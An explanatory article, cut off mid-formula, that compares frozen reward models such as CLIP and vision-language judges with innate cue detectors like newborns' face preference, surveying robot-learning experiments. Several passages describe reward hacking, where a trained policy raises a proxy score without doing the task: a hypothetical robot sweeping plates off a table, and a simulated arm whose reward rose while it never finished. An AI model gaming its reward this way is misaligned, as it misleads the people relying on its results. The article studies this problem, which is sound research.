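# Frozen pretrained models as reward sources, compared with innate cue detectors

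## What is an innate cue detector, and what is a frozen reward model?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Often a programmer writes the scoring rule by hand. In some systems, though, the score comes from a neural network trained earlier, usually for another purpose. The network might measure how well a picture fits a caption, or how toxic a sentence is. It is called a frozen reward model because its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while the other system learns from its scores.

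An innate cue detector does a similar job in animals. It is a circuit that develops under genetic control, responds to a simple sensory pattern, and triggers a reaction, a shift of attention or a reward. The circuit changes little, but it affects what the rest of the brain learns. Both animals and machines use an easily computed signal in place of something that would be hard to specify directly, and errors in that signal can affect what they learn.

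### Newborns and faces

Newborn babies' interest in faces is a good first example, partly because psychologists have debated it for fifty years. Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975), in *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*, showed moving patterns to forty newborns with a median age of nine minutes. The babies turned their eyes and heads more for a face pattern than for two scrambled versions or a blank, and none of them had seen a real face before the test.

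Morton and Johnson (1991) write in *CONSPEC and CONLERN* that other researchers largely ignored the result, perhaps because it fitted badly with other findings. In standard tests, one-month-olds did not look longer at a face than at a jumble of its parts. Gradual learning about faces can't explain a preference that exists at birth, vanishes at one month and returns at two.

So Morton and Johnson, with colleagues, ran the experiment again with 24 babies who were 37 minutes old on average. Each baby lay on an experimenter's lap while a head-shaped board moved slowly along an arc above the baby's face. The experimenter could see only the unmarked back of the board. The babies' eyes followed a face through 48 degrees on average, a scrambled face through 40 and an empty outline through 21. Arranging the features as a face had a real but modest effect, a good deal smaller than the effect of having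 any pattern on the board.

A further experiment with 41 newborns tested what the babies were responding to. It compared the drawn face with three dark squares placed where the eyes and mouth would be, the same squares upside down, and a face with its features in the wrong places. The babies' eyes followed the face farther than the upside-down squares or the misplaced features. The difference between the face and the upright squares just missed statistical significance (p = .064), but the babies also did not reliably follow the upright squares farther than the two controls. Morton and Johnson therefore offer a three-blob detector as the simplest hypothesis, which the experiment did not demonstrate. *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline*, the fuller report of the same experiments by Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues, concludes that some aspects of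 the features themselves matter as well as their arrangement.

Morton and Johnson call the innate information CONSPEC, after "conspecifics", members of one's own species. In their account, it need only be good enough to pick out a parent's face from the things a baby commonly sees, and they suggest that two circles side by side might be enough. The most important feature of innate detectors for this comparison is that the cue has to work in the animal's usual surroundings but can be quite wrong elsewhere.

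Researchers disagree about whether the bias is specific to faces, but on either account its trigger is much cruder than a face. *Why Faces Are Not Special to Newborns* attributes the preference to a combination of general properties of early vision that happen to favour faces. One proposed property is a preference for "top-heavy" patterns, which have more elements in the upper half. Morton and Johnson's best reply comes from an experiment by Kleiner, who built a pattern with the same amounts of contrast at each scale as a schematic face but in a different arrangement. Newborns spent 69 percent of their looking time on the face, though Kleiner herself drew a different conclusion from her data. Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024), in *Face detection mechanisms*, reviewed the sensory explanations and found that none suffices alone. Chicks, for example, prefer face-like patterns without having seen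 a face, yet show no general preference for top-heavy ones. Farroni, Johnson and colleagues, in *Newborns' preference for face-relevant stimuli*, found that the preference appears only when the areas around the eyes and mouth are darker than their surroundings.

Rapid learning is a harder alternative explanation to rule out. Damon, Laboissière and colleagues (2026), in *What can face preference in newborns tell us about their face representation?*, showed pairs of adult and newborn faces to White babies two to five days old. The babies preferred the adult faces by a wide margin when these were upright and White (Cohen's d of 0.95, from 21 babies), but not when they were Chinese or upside down. This preference looks like an effect of familiarity. But the babies were choosing between two real faces after days of experience, so the result cannot explain what babies do within minutes of birth.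 Ronga and Garbarini (2025), in *At First Sight*, used ultrasound to track eye movements in the womb and report a preference for a face-like triangle of dots. An innate bias combined with quick learning after birth seems to me to fit most of this evidence.

The detector, CONSPEC, turns the baby towards faces, but the baby has to learn to know particular ones. Morton and Johnson call the system that does this learning CONLERN, and they think it may be an ordinary perceptual learner that sees many faces because of CONSPEC. The two systems affect behaviour at different ages. In a tracking test, babies of about four weeks still followed a face farther than a scrambled one, but by six weeks they no longer did. In a test of looking time, babies preferred the face at ten weeks but not at five. The learned preference is also narrower. According to *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces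 in Infancy*, newborns favour top-heavy triangles as well as faces, and by three months only the preference for faces remains. Exposure to faces does seem necessary. Kobylkov and Vallortigara describe monkeys that were raised without seeing any face and did not develop the usual face-selective areas of cortex.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

Morton and Johnson split a single ability into an innate part and a learned part. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, proposes a similar split for the whole brain. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), he assigns more than 90 percent of the brain's volume, including the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, to a Learning Subsystem, and the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, to a Steering Subsystem. For Byrnes, a part of the brain "learns from scratch" if its outputs at first help the animal no more often than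 chance would, and become useful only through learning within its lifetime. In this view, unlike the old blank slate, the genes supply the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each region learns, but not the content.

Byrnes gives four reasons. First, if the cortex starts out useless, anything useful a newborn does without learning must come from somewhere else, and Morton and Johnson do place CONSPEC below the cortex. Second, broadly similar cortical tissue handles vision, language and movement, and a single learning algorithm with different inputs would explain this apparent uniformity. Third, the adult cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations, and a genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify each connection. If the fine wiring is random, the cells downstream can do nothing useful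 with it until they learn. But Byrnes says his confidence rests mostly on the fourth reason, which is that he has spent years trying to explain facts about the brain under these assumptions and keeps finding explanations he likes. This is a better reason for him to keep working under these assumptions than for others to accept them.

Many researchers do not accept Byrnes's theory. He lists evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker among its likely opponents, since they hold that evolution equipped the cortex with specialised modules. Some findings from face research are also hard to reconcile with the theory. Kobylkov and Vallortigara report that in young chicks that had never seen a face, neurons in the nidopallium responded selectively to face-like patterns. The nidopallium is in the part of the bird brain that corresponds to Byrnes's learning side.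 They also cite brain recordings from human babies one to four days old in which part of the face response seems to come from the cortex. Both findings would be compatible with the theory if these regions were only relaying signals from a detector lower down, a possibility Kobylkov and Vallortigara raise themselves. An essay in *Asterisk* is sympathetic to the theory and cites as support a survey of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate number of cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where the theory places the innate machinery. But the essay also calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

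### How a cue can lead to a concept

If Byrnes is roughly right, concepts such as "my mother" or "someone is insulting me" form in the Learning Subsystem during life. The genome therefore cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent them, as the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner has also argued, so no gene can wire "mother" directly to reward. Byrnes's preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) treats this as a version of the symbol grounding problem, the question of how internal symbols get connected to what they stand for.

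The Steering Subsystem can use a cue instead. One of its parts, the superior colliculus in the brainstem, processes visual input separately from the visual cortex. A circuit there can respond to three dark blobs without any representation of a mother. In a baby's normal surroundings, three dark blobs in the right places nearly always belong to a human face, and very often to a parent's. Each time the circuit fires, the baby turns to look, and the learning system receives another detailed view of a real face. After enough of these views, the learning system has a model of faces, and of particular people, that is far richer than the cue and that the circuit itself could never represent.

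Morton and Johnson leave open how directly CONSPEC influences learning. It might only direct the eyes and leave the rest to exposure, signal the learning system to learn whenever a match appears, or filter that system's input. Byrnes adds links from the learning system back to the innate one, which he calls Thought Assessors. *Asterisk* describes these as learned predictors of what the Steering Subsystem is about to do. If a pattern of activity in the cortex regularly precedes an innate reaction, an assessor learns the association, and the pattern can then trigger the reaction even without the original cue.

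Cues can also build on one another. *Asterisk* describes a computational model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that starts with a detector for one object setting another in motion. The object causing the motion is usually a hand, so the detector's output can serve as a label for learning what hands look like. An innate face detector supplies the position of the eyes. Since people tend to look at what their hands are doing, the model can then learn to tell where someone is looking, which neither detector could detect alone.

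An innate cue detector depends on its cue and target occurring together. Imprinting, in which a young bird quickly learns to follow a particular object, normally its mother, relies on the same co-occurrence. An artificial pattern can trigger a detector more strongly than the natural one does, and biologists call such a pattern a supernormal stimulus.

### Policy, reward and penalty

Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can judge whether a song sounds right but contains no instructions for singing one. A learning algorithm can learn to produce the song by trial and error. The bird sings, the brainstem judges the song, the algorithm adjusts, and the bird sings again.

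Engineers call the system being trained in this loop the policy. It is a rule that gives the probability of each action or output in a given situation. The reward is a number that says how good an action or output was. In the policy gradient method, a common form of training, the policy produces a batch of outputs, each output receives a reward, and the algorithm changes the policy's weights to make outputs with above-average reward more probable and the others less probable. Almost any device that emits a number can be the source of reward, because the algorithm uses only the numbers and not how they were produced.

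The true reward is what the designers want. They can seldom compute it, certainly not the many thousands of times that training requires, so they use a proxy reward, a score that usually goes along with it. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without raising the true reward, or while lowering it. Suppose a household robot earns a point whenever a camera image resembles the words "a clean table". It can earn the point by clearing the table, but also by sweeping the plates onto the floor or nudging the camera towards a different table. If the robot does either of the latter during training and scores well, the algorithm reinforces that behaviour exactly as it would actual tidying.

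When the policy begins as a model that already works reasonably well, as a text generator usually does, engineers often add a cost for straying from that starting point. Training then maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy and π₀ the starting model. The letter x stands for a situation or prompt, y for an output that the policy produces in response, and r(x, y) for the reward. E means the average over prompts and over the policy's outputs. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a single prompt it equals

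KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where the sum runs over all possible outputs, and the objective uses its average over prompts. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy puts more weight on outputs that the starting model would rarely produce. The number β sets the price of moving away; at β = 0 the penalty disappears.

The policy that maximises J gives each output a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). Suppose the starting model produces a bad output once for every thousand good ones, and the reward model mistakenly scores the bad output five points higher. With β = 1, this policy multiplies the bad output's odds by e⁵, about 148, so it appears roughly once for every seven good ones. With β = 0.5, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the bad output outnumbers the good by 22 to 1. The penalty discourages outputs that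 are rare under the starting model, but it contains no information about the true reward, so a large enough scoring error outweighs it.

### What makes a reward model frozen

A frozen reward model is a pretrained network that supplies r(x, y) and whose weights stay fixed while the policy trains. For images, it may be CLIP, a pair of networks that map matching images and captions to nearby vectors, or a larger vision-language model, which takes images and text together and can answer questions about a picture. For text, it may be a toxicity classifier or a language-model judge, which scores or compares outputs.

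The reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback differ from CLIP because they are trained on people's judgements for the task at hand, often on the policy's own outputs, whereas CLIP was not trained with the robot's task in mind. People compare pairs of outputs, and engineers train a network so that the difference between two scores predicts which output a person would choose. In the usual version, the probability that someone prefers A to B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the network's score. Engineers commonly hold this network fixed during policy training too, so its weights may be as fixed as CLIP's.

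Some projects keep updating the reward model while the policy learns, for example by collecting new human comparisons of the policy's latest outputs. If the policy has found a bad output that the reward model scores as good (a false positive), the next round of comparisons can correct the score. With a frozen model, the mistake remains throughout training. But a frozen model needs no new human labels, and a score of 0.8 means the same thing at the end as at the start.

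*Asterisk* likens the Steering Subsystem's signals to the reward functions that train today's AI. Replacing the detector with a frozen network extends the analogy. The newborn example fits imperfectly because the face experiments measured where babies look, not whether they find face-like patterns rewarding. With that caveat, the parts correspond as follows.

| Part | Animal | Trained system |
|---|---|---|
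| Fixed source of the signal | Innate cue detector | Frozen reward model |
| What learns | Learning Subsystem | Policy |
| The signal | Innate reward, or a pull on attention | Score (the proxy reward) |
| What the signal stands in for | For example, a parent's face | The outcome the designers want (the true reward) |

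## How does a pretrained model turn an image into a reward?

Suppose a programmer wants a simulated robot to kneel. Writing a formula for kneeling in terms of joint angles is tedious, but the programmer can describe the pose in four words, "a humanoid robot kneeling". CLIP can turn those words into a reward without further training.

### How CLIP learns to match images and captions

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with text. One network, the image encoder, turns an image into a long list of numbers called an embedding. A second network, the text encoder, turns a sentence into an embedding with the same number of entries. CLIP scales every embedding to length 1, so that only its direction matters. Multiplying two embeddings entry by entry and adding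 up the products then gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

At each training step the two encoders process a batch of N pairs, and the program computes the cosine for all N × N combinations of image and caption. Only N of these combinations are real pairs. For image i, the training loss is

loss(i) = −log [ exp(Iᵢ · Tᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(Iᵢ · Tⱼ / τ) ]

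where Iᵢ is the embedding of the image, Tⱼ the embedding of caption j, and τ a "temperature" that training also adjusts. The fraction in brackets is the probability that the model gives to the right caption out of all N. A matching loss does the same in the other direction, from each caption to the N images, and training lowers the average of the two. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones. They had begun by training a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but found that matching whole captions was a far more efficient way to learn.

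This loss depends only on comparisons. If all of an image's cosines rose by 0.1, the fraction would stay the same, so a cosine of 0.3 has no fixed meaning. Small differences can also have a large effect. At τ = 0.01, the lowest value that Radford and colleagues allowed, a caption whose cosine is 0.05 higher than another's gets e⁵, or about 148, times the probability.

The loss probably also affects which details the embedding includes. Most of the wrong captions in a batch describe something else altogether, so the encoders can lower the loss a lot by encoding which objects are in a picture. Encoding whether a figure's arms are crossed or at its sides would lower it much less.

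### The cosine reward, one step at a time

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used the cosine itself as the reward. If g is the embedding of the sentence and s the embedding of a picture of the current state, both of length 1, then

R = g · s

In the kneeling task, the text encoder embeds "a humanoid robot kneeling" once, before training begins. Training then repeats these steps:

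1. The policy chooses an action, and a physics simulator works out how the robot's body moves.
2. The program draws the new position as a picture, from a fixed camera pointing slightly downwards.
3. The program stores the step without a reward until it has collected 3,200 of them. The image encoder then embeds the whole batch of pictures.
4. The program computes each picture's cosine with the sentence and attaches it to the stored step as the reward.
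5. The learning algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, uses the stored steps to improve the policy. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward will follow an action, and shifts the policy towards actions for which the critic predicts more.

CLIP stays frozen throughout. An episode lasts 100 steps and every step earns a reward, so the policy does best by getting into the pose quickly and holding it. A full run takes 10 million steps, far too many for people to label the image from each one.

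A policy can also learn a task by accident if its reward is positive at every step. In a standard test where a cart has to balance a pole, the episode normally ends when the pole falls, so any positive reward would lead the policy to learn balancing, because longer episodes collect more reward. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore removed this rule so that the policy could not learn the task without useful information from CLIP.

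The cosine compares the sentence with the whole picture, so the floor, the lighting and the camera angle all affect the reward. In another standard test, where a car has to climb a mountain, the reward peaked in roughly the right place but rose and fell unhelpfully along the way. The reward followed the slope much better after Rocamonde and colleagues gave the scene realistic textures and applied a correction described below. They suspect that CLIP works best on pictures resembling the photographs in its training data. Innate cue detectors are similarly limited outside an animal's usual surroundings.

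Even in a suitable scene, the cosine can reflect the general subject of an instruction but little of the action, and so miss the detail that decides whether the task is complete. In *FuRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) computed the cosine along the path of an expert policy pressing a button, and it did not rise steadily as the arm got closer to finishing. In a window-closing task, a policy trained with this reward moved the gripper near the window but never touched the handle.

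### Correcting for the background

Rocamonde and colleagues' correction, goal-baseline regularisation, uses a second sentence that describes the scene without the goal. For the kneeling robot, this baseline is simply "a humanoid robot". Call its embedding b. The change from b to g should then represent kneeling, and the reward can give less weight to everything else. Their formula is

R = 1 − ½ ‖ α·p + (1 − α)·s − g ‖²

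where p is the point closest to s on the straight line through b and g, the double bars stand for the length of a vector, and α is a setting between 0 and 1. When α is 0, p drops out and leaves

R = 1 − ½ ‖s − g‖² = 1 − ½ (‖s‖² + ‖g‖² − 2 s · g) = 1 − ½ (2 − 2 s · g) = s · g

which is the plain cosine again. For other values of α it helps to split the error into two parts. The step from s to p is at right angles to the line, so by Pythagoras's theorem

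R = 1 − ½ [ ‖p − g‖² + (1 − α)² ‖s − p‖² ]

The first part measures how far the picture is from the goal along the line, and the second measures how far it is from the line. Raising α shrinks only the second part.

This example uses three dimensions, though real embeddings have hundreds. Let b = (1, 0, 0) and g = (0.8, 0.6, 0), and let the third dimension represent the background. A robot kneeling correctly against an odd background has s = (0.64, 0.48, 0.6), while a robot in the neutral pose has s = (1, 0, 0). Both have a cosine of 0.8 with the goal, so the plain reward does not favor kneeling.

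With α = 1, the correction separates the rewards of the two poses. The closest point on the line to the correct pose is p = (0.82, 0.54, 0). Its squared distance from g is 0.02² + 0.06² = 0.004, so the reward is 0.998. The neutral pose is already on the line, at b, so its squared distance from g is still 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4 and its reward stays at 0.8.

It can also create a false positive. A picture almost unrelated to the task, with s = (0, 0.33, 0.94), has a cosine of only 0.2 with the goal, but its closest point on the line is g itself.

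| Picture | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pose, odd background | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.998 |
| Neutral pose | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Unrelated picture | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With α = 1, the unrelated picture gets the highest score of the three, because only position along the line now affects the score. An intermediate value keeps some of the benefit with less risk of this error. Rocamonde and colleagues found that most intermediate values worked better than 0 or 1. In the kneeling task, the correction brought the reward closer to human labels, especially with smaller CLIP models.

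### Measuring change instead of appearance

Another way to cancel the background is to subtract the embedding of the image from the start of the episode. In *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022) ask the user for two pictures, such as a closed microwave and an open one. They subtract the first embedding from the second to get the desired change, and compare it with how the embedding of the robot's camera image has changed since the episode began. The user's pictures can come from the internet, because whatever stays the same within each pair largely cancels out.

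Cui and colleagues tested this mainly by having the program search recordings of a simulated robot kitchen for images that met a goal. When the goal was given as a picture, comparing changes in the embeddings by cosine similarity worked better than comparing the raw embeddings. They also used the scores as rewards for learning from recorded data, but not for training a policy that gathers its own experience.

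The subtraction removes only what stays still. If the robot's arm moves across the view or a shadow shifts, that affects the score along with the microwave door's movement. The cosine also ignores the size of a change, so a door opened by a centimetre could in principle score as well as one fully open. Cui and colleagues consider it useful that pictures of a cabinet opening can stand for opening a microwave, but if the robot's kitchen contains both, the reward may not depend much on which one the robot opens.

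### Scoring a whole episode

A single picture of a closed drawer can't show whether the robot closed it. Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RoboCLIP*, therefore score a video of the entire episode. They use S3D, a network trained to match short clips of people doing everyday tasks with descriptions of those tasks. The program records 128 frames, keeps 32 of them, and embeds the resulting clip. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when it is

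R = z_d · z_v

where z_v is the embedding of the episode and z_d the embedding of the task. The task can be a sentence or a single video of someone doing it. The two kinds of input can even be combined by arithmetic. To specify pushing a drawer shut, Sontakke and colleagues took a video of a robot pushing a button, subtracted the embedding of the words for the button and added the embedding of the words for the drawer.

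When they instead gave CLIP only the last frame of each episode, the reward was useless for learning. They suggest that a still image contains too little information about motion. Rocamonde and colleagues had more success with single images, but their tasks were poses, which one frame can show.

Because the reward comes only at the end, the policy gets one number for 128 steps and no indication of which steps contributed to it. A demonstration video also includes details that the task doesn't require. In one demonstration, the robot opened a hinged cabinet with a twirl of the wrist. The trained policy copied the twirl, missed the handle, and opened the door by pushing near the hinge. Sontakke and colleagues also don't divide the product by the embeddings' lengths, so an episode could score higher because its embedding is longer, even if it points no closer to the task embedding.

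### Choosing among captions

CLIP's training compares each image with many captions, while the cosine reward uses only one. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, bring the comparison back. They take the caption for the goal and a set of distractors, captions for other goals that are possible in the same environment, and compute

p = exp(s · g / τ) / Σₖ exp(s · gₖ / τ)

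where the sum runs over the goal and all the distractors. The reward is 1 if p exceeds a threshold β, and 0 otherwise. They choose the distractors once and keep them for the whole of training, so that the same picture always earns the same reward. The episode ends as soon as the policy earns a reward of 1.

The main risk is that the probability shows which caption on the list fits best, even if none of them fits well. Suppose τ is 0.01 and there are ten distractors. If a picture has a cosine of 0.25 with the goal and 0.20 with each distractor, p is 148/158, or 0.94. A picture of something else, with cosines of 0.15 and 0.10, also gets 0.94. The wording of the captions matters too. In tasks on a simulated Android phone, captions in the style of "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than "Open [app]". Baumli and colleagues suspect this is because CLIP's training captions describe scenes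 and are seldom phrased as commands.

Raising β reduces false positives but also withholds the reward from more successes. Experiments in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) suggest that this is usually a good trade, since false positives harmed learning more than missed successes did. The paper proposes giving a reward of 1, at most once, when the similarity between the agent's behaviour and the instruction passes a high threshold. The threshold is set so that a chosen share of known successes, say 90 percent, would pass. How many failures would pass remains largely unknown, because that depends on how high they score. Giving the reward only once limits the damage from false positives, whereas a policy rewarded with the cosine at every step can find a misleading view, stay there and collect a high reward until the episode ends.

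### Asking a question

Newer vision-language models generate text, so a programmer can show one a video and ask whether the robot succeeded. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023) did this with DeepMind's Flamingo, but also trained the detector on human judgements of success.

The simplest reward is the model's yes-or-no answer to whether an attempt succeeded. *VLAW* (2026) reports that these answers counted many failed attempts as successes, even though its model had received some extra training. A model assigns a probability to every possible word before producing one, so the probability of "yes" gives a finer measure. In a check on 40 hand-labelled attempts, counting an attempt as successful only if this probability was above 0.8 substantially reduced the false positives.

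The probability can also serve as a running measure of progress. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) gives a model the video so far, followed by a statement that the robot completes the task, and uses the logarithm of the probability that the next word is "True" as its measure of progress. The paper compares this with an earlier method that shuffles the frames and has the model write a progress figure for each. On 33 sets of robot recordings, it measures how closely each method's scores follow the true order of the frames, where 1 is perfect agreement. With the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, the written figures reached 0.22 and the probability of "True" reached 0.87.

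A score that simply rose with time would also do well on that test, so Chen and colleagues paired successful videos with instructions for other tasks. The average log-probability of "True" fell from −1.68 to −5.04, which corresponds to a drop in probability from about 19 percent to 0.6 percent. The score therefore depends on the instruction, but even a successful video with the right instruction typically got a probability well below 50 percent. The score is useful for comparing videos but shouldn't be taken as the chance of success.

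The method is also sensitive to how the prompt is written. Chen and colleagues chose "True" because, of the words they examined, its probability differed most between successes and failures. Wrapping the prompt in the formatting that chat systems use could make the scores much worse. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which requires that formatting, the numbers it wrote out did better than the probabilities. Chen and colleagues also tried scoring the probability of the instruction itself, which worked less well. They explain that if the task is to peel an apple, an apple in view makes the word "apple" more probable, whether or not anyone has peeled it.

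A threshold that works in one laboratory may not work in another. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026, a different Chen) trained a judge on about 52,000 recorded robot attempts and adjusted its probabilities to match real success rates. The average gap between predicted and actual success rates was 3 percentage points on a robot model from the training data, but 15 points in laboratories and on robots new to the judge. On recordings from these new settings, the judge ranked a random success above a random failure 89 percent of the time when it had ten frames and any extra camera views, but only 78 percent with the final frame alone.

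No read-out can fix an error that occurs because the picture doesn't contain the answer. For another part of the test, a person watched 200 videos that robot builders had shared online and could not tell in 65 of them whether the robot had succeeded.

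## What have agents learned from image-based rewards, and where did learning fail?

Rocamonde and colleagues used their CLIP reward to try to teach a simulated humanoid robot eight poses. They described each pose in one sentence, kept the first wording they tried, and used cosine similarity without the background correction. A rater watched 100 episodes of each pose and counted an episode as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of the 100 steps. The robot succeeded in every episode at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It succeeded in 64 percent of episodes at putting its hands on its hips, and in none at crossing its arms or standing on one leg.

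The evaluation was small, with one of the paper's authors as the only rater and each figure describing a single trained policy. Rocamonde and colleagues trained four times for each pose, from different random starting points, and evaluated the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward. A score of 100 percent therefore means that the chosen policy was reliable, not that all four runs worked. Choosing by CLIP reward did make the test demanding in one respect, because it would have tended to pick any run that earned a very high reward without reaching the pose.

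Training can fail for at least three reasons, and they need different remedies. The model may give almost the same score to the goal and to something that resembles it. The scene may look so unlike the model's training data that the scores carry little information about the task. Or the policy may find a false positive and learn to produce it. Scoring a set of labelled pictures before training can reveal faults in the scores, but a policy's use of a false positive shows up only during training, when the reward keeps rising and true success does not.

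### Poses that CLIP scores alike

Standing on one leg was one of the three poses that the robot didn't fully learn, but the reward may not be the cause. The simulated robot has round feet, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that balancing on one of them is very hard or even impossible.

Hands on hips and crossed arms are different because both look much like ordinary standing. Rocamonde and colleagues suggest that CLIP can't distinguish such small differences in posture. That would fit its training, which favours the main objects in a picture over their details. They also tried the background correction on all three poses, but it can't add details that are missing from the embedding. A weak correction made little difference, and stronger ones made the results worse.

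### Scenes unlike the training data

With the simulator's original graphics, the policy trained to kneel succeeded in 36 percent of episodes. Recolouring the robot and the background to look more realistic raised this to 91 percent, and replacing the camera that follows the robot with a fixed one raised it to 100 percent. The robot, the sentence and the CLIP model stayed the same, so the pictures probably account for most of the improvement. Similarly, in the task where a car climbs a mountain, agents never learned with the plain graphics, but with realistic textures they succeeded every time at most strengths of the correction.

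Fu and colleagues got much worse results with a robot arm. They used ten tasks from Meta-World, a standard set of simulated tasks such as pressing a button or opening a drawer. With Rocamonde and colleagues' reward alone, the arm learned none of them, with or without the background correction. An agent that received only the true reward, 1 for success and 0 otherwise, succeeded in 37 percent of runs on average. Adding a small amount of image-based reward to the true reward gave 38 percent with CLIP and 28 percent with LIV, a model pretrained for robot control. The image reward didn't help on average, and LIV's seems to have hindered learning.

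In one task, the arm had to pull a door open by its handle. The policy moved the gripper to roughly where it would be after opening the door, without ever touching the handle, and got stuck there. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the simulated scenes and the model's training data. That is plausible, but the policy would behave the same way if the embedding represented the gripper's position well and the door's position badly. Rendering the scene more realistically would help decide between the two explanations.

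Their remedy, FuRL, has two parts. The first corrects the scores. The pretrained encoders stay frozen, but a small trainable network after each one adjusts its embeddings. Training uses a ranking loss:

loss = max(0, r(o⁻) − r(o⁺) + δ)

Here o⁺ is an image from a successful attempt, o⁻ is an image from a failed one, r is the reward after the adjustment, and δ is a margin set to 0.1. The loss is zero once the successful image scores at least 0.1 higher than the failed one. A similar loss ranks later images in a successful attempt above earlier ones. Neither loss can be computed before the first success, so until then FuRL ranks failed attempts by how closely they resemble a picture of the goal.

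The second part frees the arm when it gets stuck. A second agent, trained only on the true reward, takes turns with the first within each episode. It may move the arm out of the corner where it got stuck following the image reward, and both agents learn from all the experience collected.

Average success rose to 76 percent with both turn-taking and score correction, compared with 54 percent for turn-taking alone. No version learned to insert a peg or to pick up an object and place it elsewhere, tasks that require several steps in the right order. FuRL also needs the true reward throughout, so it can speed up learning on tasks that a program can already score, but it can't replace the scoring.

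### Do larger models give better rewards?

Rocamonde and colleagues trained the robot to kneel with rewards from four CLIP models of different sizes, using two runs. The success rate was zero with the three smaller models and 100 percent with the largest.

They also measured how well each model's rewards matched human labels of the same pictures. If ρ is the correlation between the CLIP reward and a label of 1 for kneeling or 0 for not kneeling, their measure is

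distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

which is 0 for perfect agreement and about 0.71 when the reward and the labels are unrelated. This distance shrank smoothly as the models grew, while the robot's success jumped from nothing to everything between the last two sizes. A steady improvement in a reward may therefore have no visible effect on the policy until the reward is good enough. The pictures in this comparison all came from a run trained with the largest model, however. A policy trained with a smaller model might have reached quite different positions, where that model's scores could be worse.

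Baumli and colleagues found a more gradual benefit when they compared CLIP models of 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters in a simulated house, where an agent had to find, lift or move objects. The larger models made fewer mistakes when judging recorded attempts, and agents trained with them did better on instructions they had not met in training. The true reward rose along with the image-based reward, though it stayed lower. They saw no point at which the true reward began to fall, but they limit this claim to their training budget.

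From results like these, Rocamonde and colleagues concluded that such rewards are "remarkably robust as long as the VLM is large enough". Their experiments support the narrower claim that a larger CLIP model gave better rewards in these tasks. They left it to future work to test how well the rewards hold up when policies optimise hard against them.

More recent results suggest that larger models are not reliably more accurate. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) had 22 vision-language models score 2,831 videos of real robots from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69 points on average and the full GPT-5 by 0.81. Within the open Qwen3-VL family, the version with 8 billion parameters did better than those with 4 billion and 32 billion. Accuracy also varied widely between sets of recordings. Gemini 3 Pro's average error was 0.37 points on one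 set and 1.49 on another. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more accurate, but a good average would still not show that a model is accurate in a particular laboratory.

### Reward that rises without success

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained policies on rewards from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. Given five frames from the episode so far, the frozen model was supposed to output 1 if the robot had completed the task and 0 otherwise. In their first example, a simulated arm had to pick up a nut and put it on a peg. Over five runs, the model's reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task.

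Figures later in the paper suggest why. Gumbsch and colleagues cut successful demonstrations of the task into clips, each running from the start to a different moment, and queried the model on every clip. It output 1 for 5.3 percent of the clips in which the nut was not yet on the peg, but for only 0.6 percent of those in which it was. An unfinished clip was almost nine times as likely to earn the reward as a finished one. If the rates during training were similar, a policy would have lost reward by learning to finish the task.

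This example was set up to make the problem easy to see. The model gave a reward at every step, so the policy had many chances to collect false positives. In the main experiments, the model gave a reward only at the end of each episode. There, the model's rewards sometimes produced a policy that worked, though it was usually much weaker than one trained on the true reward.

A model can also fail without giving any false positives. In a task where the arm had to pull a box with a stick, the model output 0 for every clip, whether or not the task was finished. A policy can't exploit or learn from a reward that is always 0.

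### Rewriting the instruction

Gumbsch and colleagues' remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the model's weights alone and changes the instruction. It needs a few demonstrations, three for each simulated task, in which someone has marked the moment of success. Cutting each demonstration into clips turns these into a few hundred labelled examples. The search then repeats the following steps 100 times:

1. A second vision-language model receives the current instruction, its error rates, one demonstration and five clips that the reward model got wrong.
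2. It explains the mistakes and writes a new instruction.
3. The reward model answers for all the clips again, using the new instruction.
4. The program keeps the new instruction if its score is higher than the old one's.

The score for an instruction p is

O(p) = TNR(p) + 0.01 · TPR(p)

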